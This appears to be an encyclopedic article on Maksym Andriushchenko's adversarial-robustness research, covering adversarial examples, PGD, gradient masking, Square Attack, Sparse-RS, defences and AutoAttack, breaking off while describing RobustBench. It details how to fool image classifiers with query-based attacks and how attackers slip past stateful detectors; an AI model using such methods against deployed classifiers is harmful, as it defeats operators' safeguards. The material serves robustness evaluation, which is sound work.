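# Maksym Andriushchenko's work on adversarial robustness: Square Attack, RobustBench and the move to language models

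## Adversarial examples and unreliable claims of robustness, up to 2019

Maksym Andriushchenko is a machine-learning researcher who leads a group on AI safety and alignment in Tübingen, Germany. His earlier work was on adversarial robustness, the ability of an image classifier to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters the image to make it fail. With colleagues he produced Square Attack (2019), a method for finding such alterations without looking inside the classifier, and RobustBench (2020), a public leaderboard for defences. Both address a long-standing problem in the field. Researchers kept publishing defences that did well in their own tests but failed when others tested them.

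Andriushchenko earned his master's degree at Saarland University and the University of Tübingen. He first published on adversarial robustness with Matthias Hein, who was then at Saarland. Hein later moved to Tübingen, where Francesco Croce worked with him. Andriushchenko went to EPFL in Lausanne for a doctorate under Nicolas Flammarion. He finished it in 2024 and returned to Tübingen in September 2025, according to the Tübingen AI Center's announcement *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*.

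### Small changes that alter the answer

An image classifier takes in pixel values, computes a score for each class, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. They got AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, to label a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich" by making changes too small for a viewer to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

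Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. So the harmful changes are rare among all the possible small ones, and an attacker has to search for them. Many of the adversarial images also misled networks with a different design or different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same weakness. Theorists are still working on why it happens, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

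The formal definition that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use has three parts. Let x be an image with correct class y and pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f_k(x) be the score for class k. Another image x′ is an adversarial example for x if

- the predicted class changes: argmax_k f_k(x′) ≠ y;
- the change stays within a limit: ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε;
- x′ is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

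The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm p. In the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to each pixel value separately. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, so every value may change at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. In the ℓ2 norm, ε caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can shift one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by half the brightness range, or shift all of them by a little over two steps each. Both norms are rough stand-ins for "looks the same to a person", but anyone can check whether a change is within the budget.

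A threat model states what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how fast the model's error changes with each pixel value. In a score-based black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the scores the model returns. A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, because a network that withstands ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 may fail at 16/255 or under an ℓ2 budget.

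### PGD and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. Each step then moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and puts it back inside the allowed region if it has strayed out. For the ℓ∞ norm the rule is

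x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed region, which amounts to clipping each pixel value. Only the sign of the gradient enters, so every value moves by the full α, up or down. An attacker can repeat the whole run from a new random starting point, which is called a restart, and needs only one run to succeed.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the basis of a defence. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. They looked for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

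min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization problem, and the defender solves the outer minimization problem. In practice, the defender runs PGD on the training images and trains the network on the results, which is called adversarial training. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

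They also argued that PGD was close to the strongest possible gradient-based attack. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that uses only gradients, though they allowed that the loss might have isolated, much higher peaks that PGD would seldom reach. Their evidence came from networks with ordinary or adversarial training, so it did not cover several defences that soon appeared and reshaped the loss in other ways.

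### Why a measured robustness is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. A successful attack on an image proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a better attack might succeed where one has failed, because no attack tries every allowed change. Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

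A network's true robustness can be computed in principle, but this is impractical for large networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case computing time grows extremely fast with network size. The difficulty comes from the ReLU, a unit that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit has two cases, so a naive check of a network with n units can require solving as many as 2^n linear problems. Their algorithm avoids much of this splitting and could verify aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, an order of magnitude more than earlier methods could handle, but image classifiers are far larger.

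One way out is to settle for a lower bound, a guarantee that may be pessimistic but that no attack can break. This is where Andriushchenko's work in the field began. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived for each individual image a distance within which the decision cannot change. Suppose the classifier prefers class c to class j by a margin of 2, and suppose that nowhere near the image can this margin shrink faster than 4 per unit of distance. Then no change shorter than 0.5 can overturn the decision. Their theorem says the same for all rival classes at once. The decision is safe for every change of length up to

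α = max over R of min { min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / M_j(R), R },

where M_j(R) is the greatest steepness of the difference f_c − f_j within distance R of the image. (For the ℓ2 norm, steepness is the ordinary length of the gradient.) The R inside the braces is there because the steepness bound holds only within that distance. A larger R covers more ground but may take in steeper terrain, so one searches for the best compromise.

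Earlier work had suggested controlling a classifier's steepness over all possible inputs. Hein and Andriushchenko objected that an ideal classifier is nearly flat inside each class and steep at the borders, so a global figure reflects only the borders. In their experiments, measuring steepness locally gave guarantees up to eight times better. They also added a training penalty for steep score differences at the training images. This improved robustness on MNIST with little or no loss of accuracy, but the results on CIFAR-10 were mixed.

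The guarantees covered only kernel methods (an older family of classifiers) and networks with a single hidden layer, because the computation grows rapidly with each further layer. For a 32-layer network, they could report only that their attack now needed changes two to three times as large. Because this result came from an attack, it again gave only an upper bound on the smallest change that would fool the network. They called tight guarantees for deep networks a major open problem, and researchers continued to rely on attacks for large classifiers.

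### Gradient masking

If robustness is measured by running attacks, anything that makes the attacks fail will look like robustness. This happens most often through gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients uninformative, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat models the defenders had chosen. Some defences ran the image through a processing step that has no usable derivative. The attackers kept that step when computing the output, but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. For defences that added randomness, they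 averaged the gradient over many random draws. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attacks.

Masking does not require an exotic defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that the mere scale of a network's outputs can cause it. A network's raw scores, its logits z, usually pass through a formula that turns them into probabilities p summing to one. The usual loss for PGD is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, and its gradient with respect to the image is

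(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i ∇z_i.

Multiplying all logits by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, because the highest logit stays the highest, but it pushes the probabilities to the extremes. With two classes and logits of 5 and 3, the class with the higher logit has a probability of 0.88. With logits of 500 and 300, the other class has a probability of about 10^−87, which standard single precision rounds to zero. Every coefficient in the gradient is then zero too. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would still move the image, but the sign of an exact zero is zero and the image does not move.

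To demonstrate this, Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 network whose logits were already this large and divided them by 10, 100 and 1,000. At the original scale, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits restored the gradients and lowered the measured robustness, without changing the network's decision on any image. The network classifies 81.30% of unaltered test images correctly. Under PGD on the cross-entropy loss, its accuracy was still 78.94% with each of three step sizes. Its accuracy was about 40% under PGD on the difference between the logits, and 40.22% under AutoAttack, their combination of four attacks. The network's creators had reported 43.17%, so they had not been misled, but someone evaluating it less carefully could have reported nearly 79%.

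Athalye and colleagues listed signs that a defence may be masking its gradients. One is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker knows strictly more. Another is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. An attack with an unlimited budget should also always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is flawed. They cautioned that the signs might not catch every case, but researchers came to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some defences mask their gradients without showing the signs.

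### Logit pairing and the cost of ten thousand restarts

The case that led most directly to Square Attack began with *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Its main method trains a network to give similar logits to an image and to its adversarial version. Two variants use less computation and need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give similar logits to pairs of ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%.

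Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the whole family. Kannan and colleagues had not released models for the two cheap variants, so the testers trained their own. Then they varied the settings of PGD, which most papers left at their defaults. These are their results on 1,000 MNIST images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3:

| Training method | No attack | PGD, 40 small steps, 1 run | PGD, 200 large steps, 1 run | PGD, 200 large steps, 10,000 restarts |
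|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The two variants that needed little computation appeared robust almost entirely because the attack failed. Plots of the loss around individual images showed a surface with many local peaks, where PGD climbed the nearest one and stopped. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues had not encountered this situation in their own networks.

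Adversarial logit pairing held up better, and on MNIST it roughly matched adversarial training. But the gain was much smaller than Kannan and colleagues had claimed, and a model they had released dropped from 31.8% to 3.6% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the remaining advantage was real or came from a distorted loss surface. Their method could not settle the question because they ran only 100 restarts on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

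The reason for stopping at 100 was probably the amount of computation, since ten thousand restarts of 200 steps require up to two million gradient computations for one small black-and-white digit. Andriushchenko and colleagues later called this "computationally prohibitive", and reached similar figures on most of these models with a single run of Square Attack. Results that depend on restarts are also awkward evidence, because nobody can say in advance how many restarts are enough.

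An attack that doesn't use the gradient should work whether or not the gradient is informative. But most score-based attacks of the time estimated the gradient by comparing the scores of nearby images, so they had the same problem as attacks that used it directly. Mosbach and colleagues had tried one of these, SPSA, and logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy against it on MNIST, far above the true figure. Some attacks avoided gradient estimates entirely by 2019, but black-box attacks in general still needed many queries per image, and some succeeded much less often than white-box attacks.

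## Square Attack: fooling a classifier by random search, 2019 to 2020

Random search, which Rastrigin introduced in 1963, is one of the simplest optimisation methods. It tries a random change and keeps it only if the objective improves. It needs no gradient, but an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and most random changes to so many values achieve very little. Andriushchenko and colleagues worked out which random changes are worth trying.

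### The algorithm

The attacker tries to lower the margin loss, the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class:

L = f_y(x̂) − max_(k≠y) f_k(x̂).

The loss is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. Computing it takes one query, but the classifier has to return its scores. If it returns only the predicted label, nearly every query returns the same label and the attacker cannot tell whether a change helped. Other attacks work from labels alone, but they need thousands of queries where score-based attacks need dozens, according to Chen, Huang and colleagues (*Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, 2022).

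For the ℓ∞ norm, the attack runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel up or down by ε at random.
2. Choose a random position for a square of side h and a random sign for each colour channel. Add 2ε or −2ε, according to the sign, to every value of that channel inside the square.
3. Clip every value so that it lies within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
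4. Query the classifier. Keep the square if the loss has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
5. Go back to step 2 until the classifier is wrong or the queries run out.

The step of 2ε is the distance between the two ends of a value's allowed range. If ε = 0.05 and a pixel value has moved from 0.40 to 0.45, a negative step lowers it to 0.35, while a positive step raises it to 0.55 and clipping returns it to 0.45. Every value therefore stays at one end of its range, except where pure black or white cuts the range short. Andriushchenko and colleagues had noticed that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually look like this, so they didn't use queries to test values in between.

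The squares shrink as the attack goes on, much as gradient methods reduce their step size. On an image w pixels wide, the side length h is w√p rounded to the nearest whole number, where p is the share of the image that a square covers. With a limit of 10,000 queries, p halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On a 224 by 224 image with p starting at 0.05, the side shrinks from 50 pixels to 35 after the first halving and 3 after the eighth. The starting value of p is the only setting the attacker chooses.

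The ℓ2 version needs a different update, because all pixel values share one budget. The attacker starts from a 5 by 5 grid of tiles that already uses the full budget. Each step picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed budget in the other. The new pattern has two peaks of opposite sign that fade outwards, imitating the localised perturbations typical of this norm. The step also reuses any budget lost to earlier clipping, so the perturbation has length exactly ε before the next clipping.

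### Why squares, and what the theory covers

The argument for squares rests on how convolutional networks process an image. The first layer slides a small filter over the image, often 3 by 3 pixels, and computes a weighted sum at each position. A perturbation can change this sum by at most ε times the total absolute weight of the filter cells it covers, so the largest change is possible only where the whole filter lies inside the altered area. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the nearest shape to one contains the most positions where the whole filter fits. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 such positions, a 3 by 12 strip contains 10, and a line one pixel wide contains none. The proof only bounds the change in the first layer, and a large change there may not affect the class scores.

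Their second argument for using one sign per colour channel was that the gradient of the loss tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels. If the gradient is constant across a square of side h, h² changes with the same sign add up to an effect proportional to h². With independent signs, most of the changes cancel and the effect is proportional only to h, which makes it about fifty times smaller for a square of side 50.

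There is also a convergence theorem. Let g be a loss whose gradient changes at a rate of at most K, and let the search take T steps of size γ/√T. Then

min over t ≤ T of E‖∇g(x_t)‖ ≤ (2 / (γ c √T)) · [ g(x_0) − E g(x_(T+1)) + γ²CK/2 ],

where C limits the size of the updates, and c > 0 guarantees that they overlap to some extent, on average, with every possible direction. The bound shrinks as 1/√T, so the search eventually reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. Such a point may or may not be an adversarial example.

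Square Attack does not satisfy the condition on overlap. For example, if a direction alternates between +1 and −1 like a checkerboard, a 2 by 2 square with a single sign always covers two of each, so its overlap with that direction is zero. The theorem covers only a variant that draws a separate sign for every pixel, which does satisfy the condition. It also does not account for the perturbation budget, and it assumes a smooth network, which rules out ReLUs. The theorem therefore makes random search plausible, but the evidence for the actual attack is experimental.

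To see which design choices mattered, Andriushchenko and colleagues changed them one at a time on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, with ε = 0.05. Every version fooled the network on every image that it had originally classified correctly, but the cost varied widely:

| Pixels changed in each step | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | one per pixel and channel | stripes | 401 | 48 |
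| Scattered at random | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per pixel and channel | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Most of the saving comes from changing neighboring pixels. Rectangles of random proportions do nearly as well as squares, so the exact shape matters much less than the theorem about filters might suggest. The variant with the convergence guarantee, shown in the third row, needs about twice as many queries as the final attack.

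A more sophisticated search does not seem to help. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) combined the same kind of squares with an optimiser that moves a group of candidate solutions together. On the hardest ImageNet network, this method needed 227 queries on average and failed on 1.2% of images, while Square Attack needed 197 and failed on 0.3%.

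### Results on ordinary networks

The main comparison used 1,000 ImageNet images, three ordinarily trained networks and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The strongest rival by average queries was SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient. Bandits estimates the gradient itself and reuses what it learned in earlier steps. The table gives the average number of queries for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, with the share of failed attacks in brackets:

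| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. The results also varied little across random seeds. In ten runs on ResNet-50, the average was 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2.

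A budget of 0.05, or 12.75 of 255 brightness steps, was usual in such comparisons, but it leaves visible marks. With a budget of 4/255, which a viewer doesn't notice, Square Attack needed between 424 and 1,013 queries on average and failed on up to 5.4% of images. It also doesn't minimize the perturbation, since it uses the whole budget from the first query. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compared it with a newer general-purpose method on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and reported that Square Attack succeeded on all of them but that the other method's perturbations were much smaller.

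In the ℓ2 tests on Inception v3 with ε = 5, Square Attack failed on 7.1% of the images, while a rival called SimBA failed on 35.5%. SimBA averaged fewer queries, 651 against 1,100, but these averages count only successful attacks, so SimBA's left out the hard images. On the images where Square Attack, SimBA and Bandits all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries, Bandits 536 and SimBA 647.

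All these attacks were untargeted, so any wrong class counted as success. In targeted attacks, which had to produce one particular wrong class, Square Attack still performed best for ℓ∞, with no failures and 4,584 queries on average. For ℓ2 it failed on 33.5% of images, more often than Bandits (24.5%) or SimBA (25.5%).

### Results where gradients mislead

The number of queries matters when attacking an online service, but for testing defences it matters more whether the attack works when gradients are masked. Mądry and colleagues had trained their MNIST network against ℓ∞ changes, and earlier work had found that PGD gives misleading results when it attacks this network under the ℓ2 norm. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the network's robust accuracy was 69.2% after one run of PGD, 36.0% after 100 restarts, and 2.4% after one run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries. Avoiding the gradient was not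 enough by itself, since SimBA also searches without estimating it and left robust accuracy at 75.8%.

Square Attack gave a similar result on the logit pairing models, with one run of at most 20,000 queries. On MNIST it reduced the accuracy of clean logit pairing to 6.1% and of logit squeezing to 2.6%, where PGD with 10,000 restarts had left 4.1% and 5.0%. On CIFAR-10 it reduced them to 0.2% and 7.2%, against 0.0% and 1.7% for PGD with 100 restarts. PGD was the stronger attack on three of the four models, but a single run of Square Attack came close enough to show that none of them was robust.

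Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested a newer defence, post-averaging, which averages a network's output over many points around the image. Its accuracy under PGD was 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, but Square Attack reduced it to 15.8% and 0.4%.

Square Attack did well even against adversarially trained networks. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, this time under the ℓ∞ changes it was trained for, the best white-box attack reduced accuracy to 88.13% and Square Attack reduced it to 88.25%. On TRADES, another well-known MNIST network, Square Attack lowered the best known figure from 93.33% to 92.58%. Both results took 50 restarts of 20,000 queries, or up to a million queries per image. The attack still needed restarts against robust networks, but it was a useful complement to PGD, and Croce and Hein included it in AutoAttack.

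### A learned schedule

The halving points are set by hand, and the choice matters most when queries are scarce. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, replaced them with two very small neural networks. One sets the size of the next square, and the other chooses its colour from the eight combinations of signs. Both take as input how far the attack has progressed and how often recent squares lowered the loss. The researchers trained both networks with gradients on one CIFAR-10 classifier of their own. After that, the attack needs no gradients and still works on other classifiers.

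With 500 queries, the learned version lowered the measured accuracy of 16 robust CIFAR-10 models by an average of 4.3 percentage points more than the better of two hand-set schedules. With 5,000 queries, the gain was only 0.4 points, and the learned version did slightly worse on one model. The gain was much larger for targeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50 with 2,500 queries, the original attack failed to produce the target class for 62.5% of the images, compared with 27.8% for the learned version.

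The learned behaviour is easy to interpret. The size network uses large squares for longer when they keep succeeding, which a fixed schedule cannot do. The colour network uses black and white squares more often than squares of other colours.

### Sparse-RS: changing a few pixels or a patch

Random search can also handle threat models that are difficult for gradient methods. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who may change only k pixels but may change them completely. Gradient methods work best when they can move gradually through the allowed region, but here each pixel is either selected or not. Random search only has to propose valid choices. Sparse-RS starts with k random pixels in extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of them for other pixels with new random colours and keeps the swap if the loss falls. It swaps fewer pixels over time.

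When Sparse-RS changed 50 pixels, about 0.1% of an ImageNet image, VGG-16 misclassified 98.2% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8%. The best white-box attack on the same task, a version of PGD, reached 87.0% and 81.2%. Since a white-box attacker could also run Sparse-RS, the gap shows how poorly the existing gradient methods suited the problem.

Croce and colleagues analysed a simplified case, a linear model with d yes-or-no inputs. Measuring the weight of every input takes about d queries. But an attacker may be content with any k of the m most damaging inputs, and if the search swaps one input at a time, the expected number of queries is below

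(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k).

For d = 150,528, k = 50 and m = 50,000, this comes to about 890 queries. The attacker needs so few because there are many good answers and any of them will do. Andriushchenko later used the same method on text, where the choices are also discrete.

Sparse-RS also covers adversarial patches, small areas of an image that the attacker can fill and place freely. On these, a gradient-based white-box attack still did better than random search. With a 20 by 20 patch, random search fooled VGG-16 on 87.8% of images, while the white-box attack fooled it on 98.3%. With a 40 by 40 patch and a fixed target class, the figures were 72.7% and 99.4%.

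### Defences that falsify the scores

The operator of an online classifier can interfere with a score-based attack by returning misleading scores, without making the network more robust. AAA, a defence by Chen, Huang and colleagues, does this without changing the predicted class. It divides the range of the margin loss into intervals, 6 wide by default, and reverses the loss inside each one. If a change lowers the true loss from 5 to 1, the attacker sees it rise from 1 to 5 and discards the change. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0.09%. Accuracy under the same attack was 67.44% with adversarial training and 80.59% with AAA.

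These last two percentages measure different things, because an adversarially trained network has fewer adversarial examples, while AAA only makes them harder to find through the scores. Chen and colleagues wrote that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness. They also tested an attacker who knows about the reversal and accepts changes that raise the loss. After 100 queries, this attack lowered accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%. A second version of AAA, which bends the loss into a sine-like wave, kept 76.41% accuracy against the same attack.

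Two groups broke the second version with an attacker who changes direction whenever the search stalls. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) lowered accuracy on one ImageNet network from 61.7% to 41.5%. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashbtani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) raised the success rate of Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network from 45.8% to 81.4%. Their successful attacks took about 2,900 queries on average instead of 115, so AAA still slowed the attack.

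Each group then proposed its own defence. Fu and colleagues cut the displayed loss into short pieces that alternate between the right and the wrong trend, so that an attacker cannot rely on either for long. On the same network, accuracy stayed at or above 66.3% under all four search tactics tested. Dashbtani and colleagues multiply all logits by a new random number at every query, which preserves the predicted class but makes scores from different queries hard to compare. When the random number ranged from 0.5 to 1,000, averaging ten answers to the same image raised the attacker's success rate only from 36% to 43%.

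An attacker who receives the logits, as Dashbtani and colleagues assume, can counter random scaling without averaging. Multiplying all logits by the same number does not change the ratio between two differences of logits, so the attacker can use such ratios to remove the random factor from a single answer and guide the search.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes another defence, which biases the displayed loss in a consistent way. The paper reports that this defence withstands averaging and changes of direction better than AAA or random scaling. That result is weak evidence until others have attacked the defence, because AAA's second version had also passed its designers' own adaptive tests.

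### Defences that look for repeated queries

The other approach is to detect the search itself. Towards the end of a Square Attack, successive queries may differ only in a few 3 by 3 squares, and ordinary users rarely send hundreds of nearly identical pictures. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and flagging sequences that look like an attack. They also described a way to evade this defence, query blinding, in which the attacker disguises each query so that it doesn't resemble the previous ones.

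Their detector took a lot of computation to run, and *Blacklight* (2020) pointed out that someone could get around it by using several accounts. Blacklight stores short fingerprints of every image and rejects a query whose fingerprints match earlier ones too closely, whichever account sent it. In some tests it cut the success rate of leading attacks to 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). The operator has to empty the store from time to time, and an attacker could wait for each reset before sending more queries. With a daily reset, Blacklight's designers estimated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years, a figure that *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) repeats.

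*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) describes OARS, a faster attack on detectors that reject queries for being too similar to each other. OARS uses the rejections to adjust its queries until they pass. The operator can respond with a stricter threshold, but that also flags more innocent users. For example, consecutive stills from a security camera are nearly identical, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that detectors of this kind may flag them as an attack.

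## AutoAttack and RobustBench: a common test for defences, 2020 to 2026

A careful way to test a defence is an adaptive attack, designed for that defence alone. Designing one takes an expert's time, and designers who attack their own defence can miss its weak point. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke many defences that their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues recount in *RobustBench* (2020). AutoAttack is an easier first check. Croce and Hein chose four attacks and fixed all their settings, so anyone could run them on a new defence without adjustment. They proposed it as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

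### Four attacks in sequence

The first attack in AutoAttack is Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. With ordinary PGD, the result depends heavily on the chosen step size, and extra steps add little because the loss soon levels off. Auto-PGD starts with large steps of 2ε. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the previous check, unless it already halved the step size at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The attack therefore explores widely at first and refines later, and a longer run has a longer exploration phase. Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on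 32 of 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes.

The next attack is Auto-PGD again with a different loss. Very large logits can turn the gradient of the cross-entropy into zeros, so Croce and Hein designed a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one wrong class at a time and tries the nine with the highest scores. Targeting can matter a great deal. On one CIFAR-10 network, the untargeted version left 49.40% accuracy and the targeted one 37.54%.

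FAB, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein, comes third. It searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within the budget. FAB uses the gradients of the logits rather than the loss, and it often works on networks that mask the gradient of the loss. AutoAttack ends with one run of Square Attack, using 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that have survived so far, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Here is an invented example with 1,000 images, of which the network classifies 900 correctly before any attack:

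| Attack | Still correct if the attack runs alone | Still correct after running in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 550 | 550 |
| Auto-PGD, logit ratio | 500 | 490 |
| FAB | 510 | 485 |
| Square Attack | 600 | 482 |

The robust accuracy is 48.2%. Square Attack is the weakest of the four here, but it still fools the model on three images where the others fail. Averaging the four results would give 54.0%, which overstates robustness because a real attacker can try every attack. An earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, drew criticism for averaging this way.

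### What AutoAttack found in published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Forty-nine of the models were deterministic, so they always gave the same output for the same image. For 48 of these, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST network fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%. The one exception was a network that its designers had tested with 180 restarts of PGD, and AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 percentage points of theirs.

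They also tested nine randomised models, using attacks that averaged over 20 runs of the network to cancel the randomness. All nine did worse than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

No single attack would have been enough to test every defence. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% with the logit ratio loss. Another kept 58.13% under FAB and 71.43% under Square Attack, but only 0.53% under Auto-PGD with the logit ratio loss. That version of Auto-PGD was the most dependable attack, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest or tied for strongest on all nine networks.

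For a few networks, a mathematical guarantee of robust accuracy also limits how much AutoAttack could be overestimating it. One MNIST network in the test was guaranteed at least 93.32% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it was off by at most 0.64 points. For a small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench's leaderboard, the guarantee is 32.24% and AutoAttack's figure is 32.64%. But the designers had trained both networks to be easy to verify, and AutoAttack may be less accurate on others.

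The test also changed the ranking of defences. The most robust models all used variations of adversarial training, and several that had been reported to beat the original version by Mądry and colleagues turned out to be much weaker.

### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench turned this one-off comparison into a permanent leaderboard. Earlier competitions had deadlines, so they recorded only the best defences of their year. Another site, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to attack the listed defences, but too few did. Croce and colleagues decided to run AutoAttack on every entry themselves and add any results from volunteers.

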